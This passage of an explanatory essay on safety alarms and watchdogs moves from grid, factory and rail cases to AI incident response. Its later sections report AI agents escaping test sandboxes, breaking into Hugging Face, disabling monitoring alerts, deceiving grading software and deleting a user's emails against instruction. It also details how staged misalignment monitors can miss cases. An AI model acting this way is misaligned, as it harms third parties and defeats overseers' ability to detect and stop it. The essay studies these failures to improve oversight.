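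If FirstEnergy had detected the stall within a minute, its operators would have had about 50 minutes before the line failure at 15:05. They could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly, and would have had good reason to believe AEP's first call. It is less certain that they would have prevented the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted it. That is about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its operators did not attempt it by hand in the 24 minutes after one of them reported the computer problem. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blames the decisions and inaction of people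 and organisations.

### What a heartbeat has to prove

A failed system cannot be relied on to report its own failure, so something else must detect its silence. The system sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and the receiver runs a watchdog, a timer that each heartbeat resets. If the heartbeats stop, the timer runs out and triggers a preset action, such as sounding a horn or starting a shutdown.

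A heartbeat proves only that the parts that produce and carry it are working. If FirstEnergy's main server had sent one, it would have continued until 14:41, 27 minutes after the last alarm, and resumed at 15:08 with the alarm software still frozen. A better heartbeat would have been an artificial alarm, fed in with the incoming data every minute and checked for by a timer at the operator's console, because these alarms would have stopped arriving as soon as the alarm software stalled.

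NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a later standard for grid operators, calls for a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples and explains that a stall of the alarm software must not also stop the monitor. The monitor may run within the same computer system, since the drafters removed the word "independent" from an earlier version. A separate device would be safer, because the shared system could fail in an unforeseen way. At FirstEnergy, the backup server was a separate machine, but the alarm software was still stalled when it was transferred there, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

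The document also suggests marking measurements as suspect if they have not changed within a set time. That could have exposed the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Suppose a system sends one heartbeat a second, the link loses 1% of them independently, and the watchdog shuts down a machine after three consecutive misses. The chance that any three particular heartbeats in a row are all lost is

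0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. With one heartbeat a second, a working link therefore causes a false shutdown about once every million seconds, or every 12 days. Waiting for more misses makes false shutdowns rarer but leaves a dead link unnoticed for longer.

| Consecutive misses allowed before shutdown | Average time between false shutdowns | Longest time before the watchdog reacts | Distance a train travels in that time at 300 km/h |
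|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1 second | 83 metres |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 2 seconds | 167 metres |
| 3 | 12 days | 3 seconds | 250 metres |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 4 seconds | 333 metres |
| 5 | 320 years | 5 seconds | 417 metres |

In each row, the machine shuts down on the last miss. Each extra second of waiting makes false shutdowns about 100 times rarer, which is usually worth the delay. If the link fails once a year, a limit of three misses produces about 31 false shutdowns for every real one, and operators would soon learn to reset the machine without checking. With a limit of four, about three in four shutdowns are real.

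A site with many links needs a longer limit. With 100 links and a limit of three, some machine will stop falsely every 2.8 hours.

The figures in the table hold only if losses are independent. If a radio link drops out for four seconds every day, a limit of three or four will cause a false shutdown each time, but a limit of five usually won't.

Sending heartbeats more often doesn't avoid the trade-off, because heartbeats sent closer together are much more likely to be lost together. With ten a second and a limit of five misses, the watchdog reacts within half a second. False shutdowns would come only once every 32 years if losses were independent, but a single burst of interference can wipe out all five heartbeats.

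The right limit also depends on how much time there is to act. The tank in the first section has four spare minutes, so its warning system can wait 30 seconds before reporting a dead gauge. A press that could crush a worker's hand may have to stop within a fraction of a second.

### Checking every safety message

Messages can also arrive damaged, late or from the wrong sender, and a heartbeat alone will not reveal this. Factories handle these faults with a safety communication layer, software at both ends of a link that checks every safety message. The layer applies the end-to-end argument by treating the network in between as a "black channel" and not relying on the network's own error checks.

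IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2024), names eight kinds of communication error. The table uses the example of an emergency-stop button on a conveyor that regularly sends either "run" or "stop" to a controller. The last column follows the OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of the specification for its safety layer.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference turns "stop" into "run" | Checksum |
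| Unintended repetition | The network resends an old "run" after somebody presses the button | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Incorrect sequence | An earlier "run" arrives after "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Unacceptable delay | "Stop" waits ten seconds in a queue | Watchdog |
| Insertion | An extra "run" appears from elsewhere on the network | Sequence number |
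| Masquerade | The controller mistakes an ordinary message for a safety message | Sequence number, sender identity, checksum |
| Wrong address | "Run" arrives from another conveyor's button | Sender identity |

No single measure catches all eight. An old "run" message that the network repeats still has a correct checksum, and a message from the wrong button may arrive on time.

PROFIsafe, a widely used safety layer, combines these checks. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), each connection has its own identity, called a codename, and both ends generate the same series of sequence numbers from it. The sender includes the current number in the checksum calculation without transmitting it, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the number it expects. The checksums match only if the data and the number are both right, and the number is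 right only if both ends used the same codename.

The receiver's watchdog timer restarts only when a message with a new number arrives, so it still runs out if a frozen sender keeps repeating its last message.

If the checks fail, the receiver replaces the data with fail-safe values, normally all zeros. Designers therefore have to make zero the safe value. For the conveyor, 1 would mean "run" and 0 "stop", so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button. The OPC Foundation's layer discards a faulty message and repeats the request, and it switches to fail-safe values only if errors become too frequent.

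After a communication error, PROFIsafe normally keeps the machine in its safe state until an operator acknowledges the fault. Otherwise a conveyor could start as soon as the link recovered, perhaps while somebody was clearing a jam. This acknowledgement permits a restart, so the operator should first check that nobody is near the machine.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the rate of dangerous failures in PROFIsafe communication below one per billion hours. That is 1% of the total rate it allows for a safety function at SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels, which leaves 99% for the sensors, the controller's logic and the equipment that carries out the action. PROFIsafe cannot detect whether a device's readings are correct, so the stuck gauge at Buncefield could have sent its false level in valid messages.

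### When a train loses radio contact

The European Train Control System (ETCS) can send trains their permission to move by radio. Each permission ends at the End of Authority, which the European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) defines as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero. If no new permission arrives, the train must stop there, whereas FirstEnergy's operators carried on when they received no warnings.

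This does not help if a hazard appears on a stretch of track the train already has permission to use. Suppose a lorry falls from a bridge onto the line. The control centre can then send one of two emergency stop messages:

- An unconditional emergency stop makes the train brake at once. ETF describes an emergency stop order as braking with maximum force until the train is at a standstill.
- A conditional emergency stop names a location. If the front of the train has already passed it, the onboard computer rejects the message. Otherwise, it shortens the train's permission so that it ends there.

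The onboard computer replies with an acknowledgement that identifies the emergency message. For a conditional stop, the acknowledgement also shows the control centre whether the computer accepted or rejected the stop. The control centre still needs position reports from the train to confirm that it has stopped.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the control centre can repeat the message, or the signaller can make an emergency call to all trains in the area. But the call and the ETCS messages usually use the same railway radio network, so one failure can block both.

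The last protection is a timer on the train. Messages from the control centre carry a time stamp, and the onboard computer checks how long ago the centre sent the latest valid one. If that time exceeds a limit, the computer carries out a preset reaction. Each railway chooses the limit and the reaction, which can be normal braking, emergency braking or no action.

At 300 kilometres an hour, a train travels about 1.7 kilometres during a 20-second limit and five kilometres during a 60-second one. Braking at one metre per second squared, it needs almost 3.5 kilometres more to stop. A short limit protects better against the lorry but stops trains wherever radio coverage is patchy. Normal braking is a sensible compromise for many lines, because most interruptions are harmless and a sudden emergency stop can injure passengers. If a railway sets the system not to react, a train that has lost contact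 will continue towards the lorry unless the driver sees it.

### Testing for hidden faults

The high-level switch at Buncefield would signal only when petrol reached it, so on an ordinary day it was silent whether it worked or not. The usual way to find a hidden fault like this is to test the device.

Suppose a switch fails at a constant rate and a test always finds and repairs the fault. Just after a test, the chance that the switch has failed is zero. It then rises almost steadily to the failure rate times the test interval just before the next test. The average is half of that:

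average failure probability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

At 0.00001 failures an hour, or about one in 11 years, yearly tests give

0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.044,

so the switch would fail to respond to about 4.4% of hazards. With monthly tests the figure is 0.37%. The formula works well as long as the result is small.

The previous section used an automatic trip that fails one time in 100. To achieve that with this switch, a plant would have to test it about every 12 weeks. If the plant tests it only once a year, the trip is more than four times as likely to fail as the risk calculation assumes.

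A partial test helps much less than it seems to. Suppose a monthly test that sounds the horn and moves the valve finds 80% of faults, and the other 20%, such as a stuck float, are found only by an overhaul every five years. The average failure probability is then about 4.7%, slightly worse than with one complete test a year. Nearly all of that probability comes from the faults that the monthly test cannot find.

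Testing can also remove protection. If each test takes the switch out of service for two hours, weekly tests make it unavailable 1.2% of the time, far more than the 0.08% from hidden faults. Monthly tests reduce the total from both causes to about 0.64%, which is close to the best possible with these figures. The plant can do better by having someone watch the level during the test.

Staff may also forget to put the device back in service after a test. If they forget once in every 100 tests, and nobody notices until the next test, that adds one percentage point to the share of time the device is out of service, however often they test. MISO's analyst made this kind of mistake when he left the five-minute trigger off. A second person should check that the device is back in service, preferably by looking at the device rather than a ticked box.

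### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually a good response to silence for a press, a train or an AI evaluation, because people can restart them later. But an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a power company that switched off its whole network whenever its alarms failed would cause a blackout.

Some machines need a safe state other than "off". PROFIBUS & PROFINET International gives the example of a burner's ventilation fan, which may be safer left running because unburnt gas could build up if it stopped. PROFIsafe therefore lets the controller order a device into a specially chosen safe state, and the device reports when it has entered that state.

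If a system cannot stop when it loses contact, the people at both ends of the link need to know in advance what it will do. When an aircraft loses its radio in cloud, US rules tell the crew to continue on the route the controller last assigned. They must fly at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that part of the route, and any altitude the controller told them to expect. A crew assigned 7,000 feet and told to expect 9,000 after ten minutes will climb to 9,000 when the ten minutes are up, unless the minimum is higher. The controller knows these rules and can keep other aircraft out of the way without hearing from the crew.

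FirstEnergy also had less drastic options than a shutdown. Its operators could have asked neighbouring utilities to read out line conditions, sent staff to substations and cut some demand. Only a full restart would have fixed the alarm software. IT staff discussed one with the operators after 15:42, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. A restart at 14:15 would have been much less risky because all the lines that later failed were still in service.

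Aircraft also carry spare sensors and computers so that they can keep flying after one fails. With three sensors, a computer can ignore a reading that differs from the other two. This works only if the sensors fail separately. In November 2014, two angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The flight computers rejected the third, which was still working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

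## How AI developers handle alerts about their own models

Staff and monitoring tools at OpenAI detected signs of trouble with the company's own AI agents four times between late May and 19 July 2026. By the fourth time, the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who missed the early stages of a blackout because no alarms reached them, people at OpenAI received several alerts and investigated them.

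The three alerts in June and July all led back to ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some reached the internet. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

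### Four signals in eight weeks

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remain unaware of the message board | Routing |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the run need not stop | Interpretation, perhaps authority |
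| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the overloaded server | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuild the server. Tests resume on 7 July | Late detection, then routing |
| 8 to 18 July | No alert, although agents break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face on 17 July whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Detection |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity by the server's accounts | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Unclear |

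The second signal came about 32 days after the first, the third eight days later, and the fourth 14 days after that. On 20 July, about 55 days after the first signal, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

People made the May observation, so no timer was set for a reply to it. OpenAI's report does not record whether the team tried to pass it on. About 40 days later, the leaders of the July response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

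On 27 June, an alert reached the on-call staff, who found its cause and identified the message board two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has not published their reasons for letting the run continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like an attack, which makes a real problem hard to distinguish from normal test activity. British train drivers face a similar difficulty because they hear the same horn for yellow and red signals. It is also unclear who could have stopped the run if the staff had advised it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that authority was part of the problem.

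The alert of 5 July came nine days after agents had gained administrator control of the server on 26 June. Responders discovered this only after the agents' activity had overloaded the server. They then removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog. These steps made sense for a flaw in a server, but responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and the leaders still did not know about that finding eight days later. Agents were on the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming.

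OpenAI then received no alert for eleven and a half days. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors were not running on these evaluations.

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The published timeline does not show when a person first opened the alert. The delay could therefore have been in paging someone, diagnosing the problem or deciding what to do, and each would need a different remedy.

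OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have". Nobody outside the company has published a check of the alert history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examines how the agents behaved, and only from 26 June to 13 July.

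Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, because other runs used the same server and OpenAI did not yet understand the problem. The responders in July did interrupt the tests, and the agents escaped again after they resumed. Even so, pausing would have been cheap compared with what followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an estimate by outside experts that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose that pausing the test would have cost $40,000 in idle computers and staff time. By the formula in the section on acknowledged warnings, pausing was the better choice if the chance of such an incident was above

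40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 4,000,000) ≈ 1%.

This uses the lowest estimate and leaves out all the harm to Hugging Face.

### Alerts at the weekend

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that its anomaly detection, which uses a language model to separate real signals from noise, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The intruder had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. It has not said how long the signals went unanswered, but the change suggests that its earlier alerting was slower at weekends.

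OpenAI's three alerts also came at weekends, one on a Saturday and two on Sundays. The 19 July alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The company had staff on call for at least the June alert, so the timing does not explain everything. But a responder may find it harder on a Sunday to reach a colleague who knows what another team saw in May.

Agents keep working outside office hours. A team that works nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, so about three-quarters of alerts that arise at random times will come when nobody is at work. An alert that arrives just after five on a Friday goes unread for 64 hours. The agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

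Responders also need tools that work during an incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and advises other companies to choose and test such a model in advance.

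### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules for alerts about its models, and the technical report added some details:

1. When a monitor finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people it pages may end the experiment.
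3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If they do not respond within a short time, software will terminate the evaluation. In August, OpenAI was still building this.

The third rule would have required responders to have a reason to let the 27 June test continue, which it did because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. They could hardly have called the alert false, since they had confirmed the activity behind it. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and this network activity might have received a lower rating. Staff may also disagree about what "false positive" means, because a responder can consider an agent's action harmless even when the alert reported it correctly. The rule would be safer if it defined a false positive as an alert about activity that did not happen or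 that somebody had authorised.

Together, the two limits allow 60 minutes between the monitor's finding and a pause. In July, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A pause after 60 minutes would probably have prevented most of the spread.

A one-hour response limit would not have prevented the first theft. The earliest confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04 the agents had shared working credentials on the message board. If the leak had triggered the alert, responders who took the full hour would have paused the agents at 05:38, 34 minutes too late to keep those credentials from other agents. To protect the targeted company, an earlier step has to trigger the alert, such as an agent leaving its sandbox.

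The 60 minutes also start some time after the agent acts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, a reviewer model checks the activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. The longest time from action to pause would then be about 90 minutes, plus the time the monitors take to examine the case.

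Pausing also takes time. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the same family of research models, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt all evaluations of a given type. Responders should treat a pause as complete only when server and network records show no further activity.

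Automatic termination is the most important of the four measures because, until it works, agents can keep running if nobody answers the page. A mistaken stop mostly wastes computing time, but frequent ones would disrupt research and create pressure to make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown as its end goal for severe problems, but has not published a date or the waiting time it plans to use.

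### What reaches a person

Monitors examine so much activity that even a very low error rate produces many false pages. If they check a million harmless pieces of agent work a day and one in 100,000 triggers a page, responders receive ten false pages a day. If each page takes one person from each of three teams half an hour, the company uses 15 hours of staff time a day on false pages, and the responders learn to expect false alarms.

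OpenAI filters alerts in stages, which it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of that post, small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, which produces many false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case and can read the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

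Each stage removes false alarms but can also discard a real one. If three stages in a row each let through 1% of harmless cases and 95% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent, only one harmless case in a million reaches a person. But

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86,

so about one dangerous case in seven is lost before anybody sees it. These percentages are illustrative, and errors may well not be independent, since an agent's plausible explanation could persuade several reviewers. The most advanced training runs and the internal coding agents skip the first stage, which removes one chance of losing a real case.

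To find what the first stage misses, OpenAI passes on a random 5% of the activity that it did not flag. This is a weak protection against a single event, which has a one-in-20 chance of selection. It works much better for repeated behaviour. If an agent does the same thing in 50 separate pieces of work, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The sample can therefore show OpenAI what its classifiers need to learn, but it cannot be relied on to interrupt an unusual attack.

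In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, the lowest estimated cost of the July investigation would have covered monitoring for $20 million worth of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company does not intend to bill customers for the monitoring.

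The monitors that existed in July could not flag an evaluation they did not cover, so coverage matters as much as accuracy. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, and all evaluations that involve tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers all other internal use with tools. Diario TI's account of the October post mentions monitoring of most but not all workloads for a wider group of models.

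### Has the monitoring worked?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It gave more detail in October. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when the company replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

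The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A future incident may look different. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached an outside website about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, so "more than 30 hours" probably refers to a later escape. If so, the replay does not show whether the monitors would have caught the first escape.

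A replay also cannot show how people would have responded. The staff who received the 27 June alert had two weeks to respond, far more than 30 hours, and let the run continue.

A real case in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. Detection and routing were much faster than in July. Stopping the run may have been harder. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the "kill switch" failed.

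Other problems took much longer to find. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian report on six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed, describes two. On 15 May, an internal model used access keys that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later. On 18 July, another unreleased model wrote unrelated instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI discovered this 22 days later. Both incidents happened before the company expanded its monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how the present system performs.

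A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks. As in the previous section, a separate system should regularly insert an artificial violation and check that the page reaches a person's phone. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test whether its controls are working, but it has not specified whether they test the whole path to a responder.

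These rules are difficult to compare with those of other developers. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published by 2025 mainly set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's term "alert threshold" refers to test results that show a model approaching such a level, which usually leaves weeks to respond. None of the frameworks set a time limit in minutes for answering an alert about a running agent, though the companies may have unpublished internal rules that do.

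### Warning the people outside

Once an agent leaves the company's systems, only someone else may be able to stop the harm. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that, during its own investigation, it had already replaced two of them and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

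Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had gone. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July did not bring this information together, because OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was safe. If OpenAI's leaders had known then what various colleagues had seen since May, they might have asked a different question. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, since Hugging Face's public notice described an attack that could have come from many sources.

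The warning of 20 July came a week after the break-in had ended. It was useful for the investigation and for replacing any remaining credentials, but it was too late to prevent the theft. By contrast, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July, one day after the alert. Software companies have long-established procedures for reporting flaws to one another. A developer whose agent is attacking another company's server needs a faster procedure, starting with an emergency contact at that company who can be reached at weekends.

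### Reporting to the authorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report AI incidents to a public authority, usually within days. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that signed it. The last row of the table shows NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing.

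| Rules | When the clock starts | Deadline for the report | Deadline for the authority's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | None apparent |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None |
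| EU, NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, then a final report a month later | 24 hours after the early warning, where possible |

All of these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of a problem, so they do not limit how long it takes to discover one. If a developer discovers an incident 22 days after it happened and California's 15-day limit applies, the state may first hear of it 37 days after it happened.

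It can also be hard to decide when a company "knows". An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the company did not make the connection between its agents and Hugging Face until 20 July. A routing failure inside a company can delay its report by weeks, or make it late without the legal department realising. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a developer needs its alerts to reach the people who decide what is reportable, as well as those who can stop the run.

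The definitions leave out many incidents. Most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face incident would qualify is debatable. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to deceive the software that graded their tests, but found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. The European code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits this incident much better, but the AI Act's duties apply to models offered in the EU, and the model behind the incident was never released.

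These deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face in any case. A five-day deadline running from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July, but OpenAI told Hugging Face on the first day and the public on the second. A report to a regulator lets the state see patterns across companies and check what they did, but the organisation under attack still needs a call because it has only hours to respond.

Of the four sets of rules, only NIS2 sets a deadline for the authority to answer. The authority must give initial feedback on the incident and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. This is more than an acknowledgement of receipt, because someone has to read the warning to write it. However, the words "where possible" weaken the duty, and NIS2 applies to an AI developer only if it belongs to one of the covered sectors. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require the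 national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, but set no deadline for replying to the company that sent it.

Under the other rules, a developer that hears nothing back cannot tell whether an official is working on its report or nobody has read it. This matters little for a report that only records a past event, but if the report warns of imminent danger, the developer should ask for the name of the official who has taken charge, and call another authority if nobody gives a name within an hour or two.

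## How a running AI agent receives a warning

The alerts in the previous section went to people, who then had to stop the agents. A warning can also go to the agent itself, which may be able to change course without losing its work. But an agent's model reads new messages only at certain points, and it can lose a warning it has already read.

### Where a message can enter

An agent repeats four steps:

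1. The model reads its context, the text that holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions.
2. It chooses an action and writes a tool call, such as a command to run a program.
3. The surrounding software runs the tool call.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model responds without calling another tool. Everything from the user's request to that response is one turn, which can last for hours. The model is usually idle while a tool runs, so a message that arrives then is delayed until the tool finishes, unless the software interrupts.

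Relay is a system that passes messages between agents. According to its documentation, *Delivery*, a message can arrive immediately, before the receiving agent's next tool call, with the next user message, or when the agent is idle.

Suppose an agent is moving files to a new server. Each tool call moves 2,000 files in 20 minutes and deletes the originals. The agent starts the first of three such calls at 12:00, and the user has already queued a request for a fourth. At 12:01 a technician finds that the new server's disk is failing and sends the message "stop moving files".

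| When the message enters | The agent reads it at | Files moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by interrupting the tool call | 12:01 | 100 |
| After this tool call and before the next | 12:20 | 2,000 |
| At the next turn, ahead of the queued request | 13:00 | 6,000 |
| When the agent is idle | 13:20 | 8,000 |

Products differ in which of these they use. In OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, a new message by default "does not interrupt a tool call that is already running", according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, and the model receives it before its next decision. Users can instead have messages wait until the run ends, or have each new message abort the run. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, the coding service handles queued messages in order after the agent finishes its current task, so the technician's warning would wait behind the request for the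 fourth batch. Replit processes the queue automatically only while the user has a workspace connected. It also offers immediate interruption as a separate option.

Interrupting an agent does not always stop the commands it is running. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a queued message normally reaches the model when the running tool calls finish. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* also describes a key that sends the message immediately. If a running command can continue in the background, the key moves it there, and the command keeps running while the model reads the message. In the example, the agent would read the warning at 12:01 while the program went on moving 100 files a minute. If the agent took two minutes to stop the program, another 200 files would end up on the failing disk.

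The wait depends much more on an agent's longest tool calls than on its typical ones. Suppose an agent spends an hour on 40 calls of 30 seconds and two calls of 20 minutes. The average call takes less than a minute and a half, but the two long calls fill two-thirds of the hour. A warning sent at a random moment therefore waits on average

2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0.25 ≈ 6.8 minutes.

If the warning had only four minutes to spare, like the one about the tank in the first section, it would arrive too late 53% of the time. Splitting long jobs into shorter calls is a simple remedy. If each call moved 200 files in two minutes, the agent would read the technician's message at 12:02.

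### Sub-agents that never see the message

An agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, each with its own context. Suppose the main agent has split the files equally among three sub-agents. The technician's message enters only the main agent's context, so unless the main agent stops the sub-agents or passes the warning on, they will finish and report success.

A message sent to OpenClaw or Claude Code may not reach its sub-agents. OpenClaw directs its steering command at the current session's active run, and sub-agents report back to the agent that started them. In Claude Code, running sub-agents continue in the background when someone presses the key to send a message immediately. A sub-agent that the main agent starts after the warning may also miss it, unless the main agent includes the warning in the sub-agent's instructions.

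An acknowledgement from the main agent doesn't show that its sub-agents received the warning. The sender needs a list of every running agent and an acknowledgement from each. The software that starts the sub-agents should keep this list, because the model could omit one.

### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting emails from her main inbox without asking.

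In a post on X on 23 February, Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer it was running on, to stop it. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces the post, and Fortune (2026) quotes it. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete them.

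Yue blamed context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the software replaces the older text with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. This would also explain the weeks of success, since a small test inbox might never trigger compaction.

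Compaction doesn't explain why her messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The messages may have waited in a queue, or the agent may have read them and kept deleting.

### How an agent loses a warning it has read

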